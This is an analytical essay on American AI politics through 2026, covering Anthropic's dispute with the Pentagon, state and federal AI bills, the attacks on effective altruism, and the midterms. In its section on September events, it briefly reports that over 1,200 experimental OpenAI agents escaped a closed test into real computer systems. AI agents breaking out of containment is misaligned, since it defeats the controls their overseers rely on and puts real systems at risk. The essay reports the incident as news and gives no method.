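The administration's dispute with Anthropic was about the company's own rules, not a law. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military but prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded that the company allow every lawful use, and Amodei refused.

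On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally applies to suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

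Sacks's accusation in October 2025 had lost Anthropic some goodwill, but the dispute over military use threatened its government business. Sacks had said that Anthropic wanted to use government to control its competitors, whereas Hegseth objected that a private company was trying to control the government. Two weeks before Trump's order, Anthropic had announced its first gift to Public First Action. The gift gave Republicans another reason to regard the company as an opponent, although the dispute had already begun.

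Several Democratic senators defended Anthropic's refusal, and the Republican senator Thom Tillis criticised the Pentagon for conducting the argument in public. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, so many people evidently admired the company for turning down the military on principle.

That sympathy did not make Anthropic a trusted adviser to Democrats. In his victory speech four months later, Lasher, a Democrat who agreed with much of what Anthropic wanted, treated it as one of two big companies trying to buy a seat. The Pentagon dispute hurt the company's standing with the administration much more clearly than it helped with lawmakers.

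### The White House framework

In March the White House published a "National AI Legislative Framework", a set of proposals for Congress. The administration still wanted a federal law to override state AI laws that conflicted with national strategy, but proposed leaving states in charge of policing, zoning and their own purchases of AI. It also asked Congress to act on child protection. In announcing the framework, it acknowledged that Americans were worried about their children and their electricity bills.

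Public anger best explains these concessions. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, called the framework more conciliatory than earlier efforts and attributed the change to the backlash. The most important concession leaves zoning to the states, so the federal law would not stop communities from refusing data centres. But Trump's December order had already exempted child safety and data centre infrastructure, so the March framework continued a retreat that had started after the defeats of 2025.

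Money better explains what stayed in the framework. The industry's donors wanted preemption more than anything else, and Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt the proposals, according to Common Dreams. But Trump and Sacks had supported preemption before the network spent anything on the midterms, so the donations may have helped keep it a priority but weren't needed to win the White House's support.

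City Journal predicted that Congress would not pass the framework, and by the end of August it had not. The delay only partly helps Leading the Future, although Rogelberg suggested that a slow Congress favours the network. Delay protects the industry from a strict federal law but leaves in force the state laws that the network was founded to override.

### Bills to stop building data centres

By March, more than eleven states were debating moratoriums on data centre construction. They included Democratic-controlled New York and Maryland and Republican-controlled Oklahoma and South Dakota.

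Anger explains these bills almost entirely. They followed local disputes, and AI money mostly went to the other side or to other causes. Public First's published aims concern safety, transparency and export controls, not construction. Advances in AI may have contributed indirectly, by making people fear for their jobs. But a moratorium on construction is poorly suited to dealing with a model that is good at hacking, because it slows every company's growth, including that of companies with careful safety practices, and does not affect models already running in existing data centres.

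The bills are better evidence that the political agenda changed than that the law did, because a legislator can introduce one to show residents that he is listening, and a state that wants the tax revenue can let it die. The local refusals had a more immediate effect, stopping or delaying specific data centres while state legislators were still debating.

### Illinois and independent audits

In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California had dropped such audits from SB 53 a year earlier. The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

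Neither network's election spending explains this well, because both concentrated on Congress and their most expensive contest was in New York. General hostility to AI made it safer for legislators to vote for regulation, but the public was mainly angry about jobs, children and data centres, and probably few voters were demanding audits of safety procedures.

New capabilities are a more convincing explanation for why audits became acceptable. In April Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release after the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By July the company was arguing that transparency alone was "insufficient" because the most powerful models were improving so quickly. It wanted developers to submit to independent evaluation, and governments to have the power to slow or block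 the release of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. New York had removed a similar ban from the RAISE Act seven months earlier.

Anthropic had an interest in describing Mythos as exceptionally powerful, and the timing does not prove that the model changed any votes in Illinois. Legislators there could also build on the California and New York laws, which had made published safety plans normal, so audits were the obvious next step. Safety advocates had been asking for audits since at least 2025, so the proposal was ready when the new models made it easier to defend.

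## September and October 2026: the campaign against effective altruism and safety donors

Until September 2026, Americans who disliked AI mostly complained about jobs, children and data centres. Then a young researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction that spread further than any earlier one. Within a week President Trump and his officials were attacking effective altruism, the movement they blamed for such fears.

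### From a resignation to "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Events in July had already made AI companies look less in control of their products. Wang (2026) gives the dates in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a closed test and got into real computer systems. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited the incident when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development.

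Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. By 25 September his posts had 173 million views, according to Johnston.

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and attracted far less attention. Fortune (2026) argued that Coxon's warning attracted more because it reached people who were already angry with the companies. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and data centres were not a political issue, so his warning had to persuade people on its merits. This fits Culpepper and Lee's idea of latent opinion, but the comparison covers only a handful of resignations, and the July break-in had also made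 Coxon's warning easier to believe.

The heads of the companies then partly agreed with him. Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed finding ways to control the speed of development.

On 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. By the next day a Defense Department account had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", which the White House reposted. Scribner reported that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser but still advised him, again used his 2025 phrase "Doomer Industrial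 Complex".

The administration feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown would bring down the stock market, according to Forlini. Effective altruists were easier to attack than the people who had just spoken. Musk had been Trump's largest donor in 2024, so Republicans could hardly dismiss him as a left-wing activist. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, by contrast, 70% leaned left, three quarters were white, and the average age was 32. Some effective altruists had argued for open borders.

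### Moskovitz's money

On 15 September Fox News published *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026). The article reported that Moskovitz's grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, was considering a $1 billion AI programme, and relayed critics' claim that he was helping to fuel a coordinated campaign of "AI doomerism".

Nobody disputes that Moskovitz funds much of the field. Saying the groups coordinate is a stronger claim, because it means they planned their message together or took instructions. A donor who spends ten years funding people because they worry about AI will end up with many grantees who say similar things, whether or not anyone organises them. Shared funding does create a problem for legislators, though. If five groups with the same donor testify for a bill, a senator may think she is hearing five independent opinions.

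Coefficient Giving has said little in its own defence. In November 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, a spokesperson told Fortune that technology and science had "drastically improved human well-being" and that AI had enormous potential. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that industry super PACs were accusing "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Coefficient Giving declined to comment, while Anthropic replied that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

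Critics' estimates of the donors' spending differ by a factor of more than forty. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises AI safety groups, put it at over $1 billion, counting what Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin had spent on studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The Bull Moose Project's estimate of $43 billion combines $5.9 billion that donors had already given with $37.8 billion that they had promised, so about 87% of the total has not been spent. The $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which is close to what the grantmaker says it has given to all its causes, including malaria and farm animals.

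The New York Post left out these distinctions when it used the report as evidence that "doomers" had been spending a fortune. It quoted Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's nonprofit, on the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, called the article "deceptive even for them". Weiss-Blatt's smaller figure is more useful, and a billion dollars is still a lot of money for a field this size.

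### The Tarbell fellows and Anthropic's allies

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to cover AI in newsrooms. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that Open Philanthropy was the center's largest donor. The newspaper published another article on the subject, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), on 17 September 2026.

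The fellowships resemble the congressional ones that Politico investigated in 2023, and the evidence has the same gap. The Examiner showed who paid, but its examples do not show that the money changed the coverage. It described a fellow at the South China Morning Post who wrote about a Chinese company that had made its research more efficient with AI, and a few days later about a study of chatbots that may harm mental health by flattering people. The Examiner conceded that some of the fellows' headlines were positive, but argued that negative ones attract more readers and often match effective altruists' concerns. If negative headlines attract more readers, though, editors have a reason to print them whoever pays the reporter. Tarbell defended its editorial independence, but that doesn't prevent a donor from influencing coverage by paying for more reporters on one subject than a newspaper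 would otherwise hire.

The word "allies" is partly accurate. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was once a nonvoting observer on its board. The New York Times reported on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that Moskovitz expected to make billions but had repeatedly said that Anthropic and AI were advancing too quickly for society to control. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduced part of the article, including Moskovitz's statement that he and his wife had invested "to promote safety". His investment is a conflict of interest, but the slowdown that many of his grantees want would probably reduce the value of his shares, which weakens the theory that he spreads fear to enrich himself.

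### METR and the comparison with censorship

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, became a target after Amodei's essay. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published on 21 September, opposed proposals to make AI companies accept outside safety evaluators. It likened the evaluators to the researchers who had advised social media companies on disinformation and whom many conservatives regard as censors.

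Some of the people involved had indeed moved from one field to the other, including a researcher who had once called for special restrictions on Trump's posts. The case against METR was weaker. The foundation objected that METR's chief executive had supported open borders and that METR worked with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. An opinion about immigration doesn't affect whether someone can measure a model's hacking ability. RAND's federal funding was also a weak objection, because by September 2026 Trump had controlled the federal government for twenty months.

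This attack mattered more than most because it targeted a specific policy. Cruz had similarly linked AI rules to censorship in his 2024 letter to RAND, so Republican readers already knew the argument.

### The Stanford Review's "premeditated effort"

Wang's investigation appeared on 29 October in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded. Wang alleged that effective altruists had made a "premeditated effort" to use the Hugging Face incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a government slowdown.

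Wang found that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, had helped organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and had been a director of Longview Philanthropy, which once received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, had given money in April to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supported Alex Bores. Wang also noted that Anthropic was among the largest sources of campaign money for Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who both introduced AI bills on 23 July.

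Some of these ties are weaker than they look. Hedley joined Longview in 2024, more than a year after Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed. Adler previously worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, so Adler seems unlikely to oppose it. Companies can't legally donate to candidates for Congress, so Anthropic's position on such lists reflects donations from its employees or its political committee. Encode publishes the names of its donors.

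The ties do make it likely that a small group of people who knew each other organised the letter within a week. That is ordinary political organising, which Culpepper and Lee expect from policy entrepreneurs after a scandal. "Premeditated" implies more than that, but OpenAI's agents caused the July incident, and no donor could have planned it. The organisers' friendships also don't explain why 1,300 employees were willing to sign a letter that many of their employers' investors would dislike.

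The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a related charge in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argued that Coxon had feared advanced AI long before he joined either company, and that effective altruists helped him choose when to go public. Coxon's history undermines the popular story of a programmer who suddenly realised what he was building. But it does not make his warning insincere, and Goertzel accepted that it "seems heartfelt". Coxon also left two months before he would have received his shares in Anthropic.

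### Who spread the attacks

Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X attacking effective altruism and AI safety. He sorted them into nine arguments, such as that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" or that AI safety is linked to the "woke left". All nine had circulated for a long time, and all became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

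Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future or Innovation Council Action, the group that Sacks supports. He concluded that the accusation of running an organised influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

Johnston's evidence has much the same weakness as theirs. He searched for accounts making these arguments, so he was bound to find people with an interest in making them, and posts can rise suddenly after a huge news story without anyone coordinating them. He also found that commentators with no known link to the industry, including a few on the left, posted heavily. His work does show that paid advocates for the industry helped spread the attacks, which many readers would not have known.

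### Criticism from the left

Left-wing critics attacked effective altruism for serving billionaires. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's rich had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called the movement "a dangerous cult" and warned that Anthropic's stock market listing would send it billions of dollars. Torres, a longtime critic of effective altruism, describes Anthropic as basically one of the movement's organisations, although Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei both deny belonging to the movement.

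These writers had no sympathy for the administration's position. Gyauch-Lewis mocked the White House for its hostility to "both effectiveness and altruism". They complained that a few rich people have too much power over AI, which is an argument for public regulation. Their criticism could still lose safety advocates some standing with Democrats, who might decide to write AI laws without help from groups that Moskovitz funds. Micah Lasher had taken roughly that position after winning his primary in June.

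### The search for Chinese money behind data centre protests

Republicans made a similar argument against opponents of data centres, but blamed China instead of effective altruism. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". On 4 June, Brett Guthrie, who had put the moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's 2025 budget bill, asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing. One of those advisers, Sacks, regularly hosted the podcast *All-In*, which had promoted the theory.

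Guthrie's committee claimed "strong evidence" of foreign influence. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) examined the two reports behind the claim, one from the Bitcoin Policy Institute and one from the right-leaning group Power The Future. The reports described shared donors and similar messages, but did not establish that any foreign government had coordinated with an American campaign against data centres. When reporters asked Trump that day whether he was worried, he said no.

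Jason Smith, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, went further. "We've tracked down Chinese money", he told NOTUS (*Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*). He was referring to donations from Neville Roy Singham, an American former technology executive who lives in Shanghai, to the news sites BreakThrough News and Tricontinental and an activist group, The People's Forum. In July his committee subpoenaed all three after they failed to hand over records (House Ways and Means Committee, *Chairman Smith Issues Subpoenas to CCP-Linked Singham Network Nonprofits*, 2026). On 22 September Smith and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Targeted News Service reported. They alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using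 tax-exempt groups and social media against American data centres, and urged the IRS to investigate (Nomani and Mizell, *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*, 2026).

The evidence of Chinese activity online is stronger. In June OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably run by a Chinese technology firm for provincial governments, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, said the debate already existed and he saw no sign that the posts had influenced it. In late August X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Both companies need data centres, so they had no obvious motive to play the problem down.

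The accusation looked weakest where people were protesting. Kevin O'Leary, the television investor behind Utah's Stratos project, said he had found "two cells" working for China. One was Alliance for a Better Utah, whose 2024 revenue was about $200,000, in line with its previous ten years, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). Its staff laughed at the charge and made a fundraising video with a hammer and sickle. The group was also suing on behalf of five local residents who said nobody had properly consulted them. The other was a political consultancy. Gabi Finlayson, a partner there, said nobody paid the firm to post about the project, "let alone any foreign government". Jim Walsh of Food & Water Watch, which campaigns nationally for moratoriums, called Guthrie's claims "disingenuous attacks" and attributed the opposition to energy bills, water use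 and pollution.

Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that his team had not found much. He couldn't rule out secret payments by China, but thought it had no need to make them because real people already held these views.

The accusations do not seem to have weakened local opposition. In University of Pennsylvania surveys, the share of Americans opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in early August, even though senior Republicans had been blaming China since May. Opposition might have risen faster without the accusations. O'Leary agreed to cut Stratos to a quarter of its planned size after the president of the Utah Senate, a Republican, raised concerns. Ryan Fedasiuk of the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, who wants more data centres, warned that "pretending AI anxiety is fake" was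 the surest way to fail.

Investigations can hurt a small nonprofit even if they find nothing, as OpenAI's subpoenas had shown. Nina Olson of the Center for Taxpayer Rights said the IRS would probably have to treat these groups as terrorist organisations, or say that terrorists supported them, to remove their tax exemptions. Federal law also bars senior executive branch officials, but not members of Congress such as Smith, from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. Senators cited that law in a letter of 2 September, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), after the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were planning action against left-leaning nonprofits before the midterms.

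### Whether the attacks changed opinion

The campaign against effective altruism was meant to make people less afraid of AI, or at least less willing to regulate it. On 23 September Forlini suggested it had done the opposite, citing a recent Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

The poll can't show that, because a single result doesn't measure a change. Telling whether fear had grown would require a poll from before 14 September that asked the same question in the same words. Even a clear rise would have several possible causes, because Coxon's posts, the company leaders' statements and the president's replies all reached the public within about a week. Respondents were also judging the danger of AI, and someone can fear AI and still distrust the groups that want to regulate it. Weakening those groups would have served the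 administration almost as well as reducing the fear.

In Blue Rose Research polling cited by Johnston, AI's importance to voters rose more in one week of September than over the previous year. In the spring, AI had ranked 29th of 39 issues in the firm's polling. But Coxon's resignation came before the attacks and had a huge audience, so it probably explains more of the rise than they do. At most, Trump kept the subject in the news by denying that it was serious.

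National averages could also hide a division by party, as they did after FTX failed. The 63% covers everyone, so it could stay the same while Republicans grew less worried and Democrats more so. In the spring, 68% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. A sharp fall in that number after mid-September would be the clearest sign that Trump's message had worked.

There is more evidence from Republican activists and politicians, though much of it dates from before September. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a group called Humans First asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before companies released them. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists had played a part in the group's origins, and that some of Trump's allies suspected it was a front for big donors.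 The newspaper's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* made a similar case about state legislatures, noting that a former Open Philanthropy official leads the Secure AI Project, which lobbies for AI bills in Republican states and does not disclose its donors. The Secure AI Project replied that politicians approached it because the public "overwhelmingly supports responsible guardrails" in every state where it works.

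Such reports are more dangerous to safety advocates than Trump's "hoax" remark. Conservatives who already want AI rules are unlikely to change their minds because of a slogan, but they might stop working with a group if they learn that the other party's donors pay for it. The advocates would then lose allies they need to pass any federal law.

The attacks had not stopped Republicans in Congress from considering warnings about AI. Fortune cited Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders as signs that politicians were now open to such warnings. Cruz's interest is notable because he had led the inquiries into safety donors in 2024, but it does not mean he would vote for binding rules. The September memo about Amodei showed that the advocates had very low standing in the White House, but the president soon adopted one of their main ideas.

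### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not just for machines far cleverer than people. An executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to adopt the term but did not change the legal definition, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

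On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they have a common standard to apply.

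The accord is a substantive concession. The president had just mocked the fear of AI, but he was now asking companies to bring in independent auditors at least a year before the Illinois law's audits begin in 2028. He signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, when AI had suddenly become more important to voters. Public pressure explains that timing better than pressure from safety advocates, whom his officials were insulting in the same month.

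The accord also works as a substitute for law. A company that misses the December deadline breaks a promise to the president but faces no fine, and a later president could let the arrangement lapse. None of the December commitments requires a company to slow down, as the employees had asked in July and the heads of three companies had said they were willing to consider. President Biden also obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in 2023, and Congress passed no general AI law afterwards. The companies may have welcomed the accord because it let them show voters an agreement with the White House while avoiding the penalties in a statute.

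The campaign against safety advocates failed to keep outside auditing off the agenda, but it may still affect who does it. Each company hires its own auditor, and a company that wants good relations with the administration might avoid an organisation that Trump's supporters have attacked. The attacks did not deter Anthropic, which announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff the kind of access its own employees have and that it had no power to veto their reports.

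## November and December 2026: the elections and the bills that followed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, by some measures their best result since Watergate. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to its clients, lists 256 House seats for the Democrats and 169 for the Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, and none would override stronger state laws. President Trump and the AI companies were both unpopular that autumn, so it is hard to tell whether a candidate lost votes because of him or because of them.

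### The retreat to safe seats

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Five days before the general election, Sledge compared federal spending records with independent ratings of each race and found that AI super PACs had put 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, where money can earn a politician's goodwill but rarely changes who wins.

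Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Another explanation is that a dollar buys less in a general election, when the parties and other interest groups are advertising too. But Fairshake, the crypto fund, still spent heavily against Sherrod Brown in the 2024 general election. Leading the Future finished 2026 with more than $20 million unspent, so it could have competed in more places, and the public's mood probably influenced its decision not to.

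In October OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had recently withdrawn a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from technology workers. This is a rare case of hostility reducing the money, and the pressure came from people in the industry rather than from voters.

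Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that AI company employees help to fund, tried to make the industry's support a liability for candidates. In October it announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates backed by Leading the Future. They were the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. It later targeted two more Republicans, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and Laurie Buckhout, a House candidate in North Carolina.

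Most of the money that AI super PACs had spent by 6 November 2026 came from groups that wanted stricter AI rules. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) used federal records to put the total at $72.3 million, of which those groups spent $44.4 million, or about three fifths.

### How the candidates did

Leading the Future spent more to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than it spent on any other competitive race. Press reports put the amount at $4.8 million, although Gage found only $3.2 million in federal records three days after the election. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

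The spending in that race is also hard to reconcile with Sledge's figure. According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, and the $4.8 million for Graham alone is 6% of that. Either much of the money for Graham came in the last few days, or the ratings Sledge used did not count South Carolina as contested.

The table shows the results in the most closely watched races, based on records that Gage and Curi published. It leaves out most safe seats.

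| Group | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (light national rules) | Jared Moskowitz won. Jimmy Gomez lost. | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout and Jay Feely lost. |
| Alliance for a Better Future (pro-AI) | None | Susan Collins, Mike Rogers and Ashley Hinson lost. |
| Public First (stricter rules) | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won. | Pete Ricketts won. Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost. |

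Five of the six Democrats won, and eleven of the twelve Republicans lost. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than the network supporting the candidate did. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, will take over Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat. The district is so Democratic that the national swing had little to do with his victory.

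### Backlash or a Democratic year

Republicans without AI money also lost. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, while the table lists only seven losing Republican House candidates. In the Senate, Republicans lost in Texas and Kansas, and Gage lists no industry network backing the loser in either state. Kansas is the less useful comparison because a group that wants stricter AI rules spent against its Republican candidate, Roger Marshall.

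These comparisons show that some Republicans lost without the AI industry's support, but not whether the support hurt those who had it. A better test would match each industry-backed Republican with unbacked Republicans in districts that voted the same way in 2024, and compare how much their results worsened. If the industry-backed candidates consistently did worse, that would suggest the money hurt them.

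All the candidates opposed by the groups that campaigned against the industry's allies lost, but this is weaker evidence of the groups' influence than it seems. Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates, and Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, opposed six. Husted was on both lists, so the "11 for 11" in Gage's guide refers to ten people. Nine of them were Republicans in a very bad year for the party, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the wave against Republicans "are hard to separate".

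The tenth, Gomez, lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist challenging him from the left, so a swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain his defeat. His loss is the best single piece of evidence that industry support hurt a candidate. But he had come within three points of losing to another left-wing challenger in 2022, before any AI super PAC existed.

Observers also disagreed about how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. WilmerHale called AI "a newly prominent issue" among many factors, noting that candidates of both parties had campaigned on jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about technology. Hashim (2026)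 wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

Hashim's view fits the results better. People can call several issues a major factor in the same vote, and the exit poll can't show how many would have voted differently without AI. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests a more modest connection, in which AI touched on issues that did decide votes, including the economy and a feeling that the government serves the wealthy.

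### Forty-one votes on data centres

Local ballot measures offer clearer evidence, because voters were voting on data centres rather than choosing between parties. Stan and Gage both report that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. Gage adds that the measures were in ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Hashim wrote the morning after the election that "over 30" measures to restrict data centres had passed. The figures are compatible because votes were still being counted. The larger total may also include votes that rejected proposals to allow a data centre.

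Opponents won 40 of the 41 local votes, but these results don't measure national opinion. A question usually reaches a local ballot because residents have already organised against a project, so these places were more hostile than average. Still, the national swing to the Democrats alone could not have produced wins in almost every vote across ten states.

Goldman Sachs responded to the votes immediately, telling investors to expect temporary construction bans that could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Irwin and colleagues reported that technology shares fell that week for the same reason. The bank was also reacting to the new Democratic governors of Georgia and Texas, so the ballot measures account for only part of its estimate.

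### The Democratic pledge

On 23 November the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's governing body, announced 12 debates for its 2028 presidential primary, the first in June 2027. To take part, candidates must sign a pledge denouncing super PAC spending and dark money, according to *To Debate in 2028, Democrats Will Have to Disavow Dark Money* (Schneid, 2026).

The pledge covers every super PAC. In the DNC's *Support from Every Wing of the Democratic Party* (2026), Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and other supporters complain about billionaires, corruption and special interests, and none of them mentions AI. They object to all unlimited and hidden money. A rule against AI money alone would have let candidates stay silent about money from crypto and every other industry. The AI networks may have added to the demand for the pledge, but the party had plenty of other reasons for it.

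The DNC can set conditions for its own debates, but it can't stop a super PAC from buying advertisements, because American courts treat independent political spending as protected speech. A candidate can also denounce an advertisement and still benefit from it. DNC chairman Ken Martin called the pledge an "imperfect step forward" (Quarshie 2026, *DNC's 2028 dark money crackdown has a problem*). The pledge applies only to the presidential primary, while the AI networks concentrated on Congress in 2026. Sanders wants the party to extend it to House and Senate races.

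If the party did so, groups that favour AI safety could lose at least as much as the industry. A Democrat who wanted strict AI rules would have to denounce the super PACs of Public First and Guardrails Alliance as well as Leading the Future's. Public First's nonprofit would also count as dark money. Guardrails Alliance said after the election that its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic", and the DNC has now applied the same principle to the group's money.

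### From banning state laws to building on them

Congress's main AI proposal of 2025, a moratorium on state AI laws, included no federal safety rules. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit advanced models for federal evaluation before deploying them, and Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed letting people sue over harmful AI products. Neither chamber voted on either bill that year.

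In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their 269-page draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

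Obernolte and Franklin then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Obernolte as lead sponsor. It required independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, and set uniform national standards to avoid what its sponsors called a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

On 19 November, two weeks after the election, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three bills have a similar structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange for advanced models to be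 tested, and the government could block dangerous ones.

| | Main proposal of 2025 | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | States could not enforce their AI laws for ten years, later cut to five | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
| Release of new models | No federal check | Government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before each release | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release |
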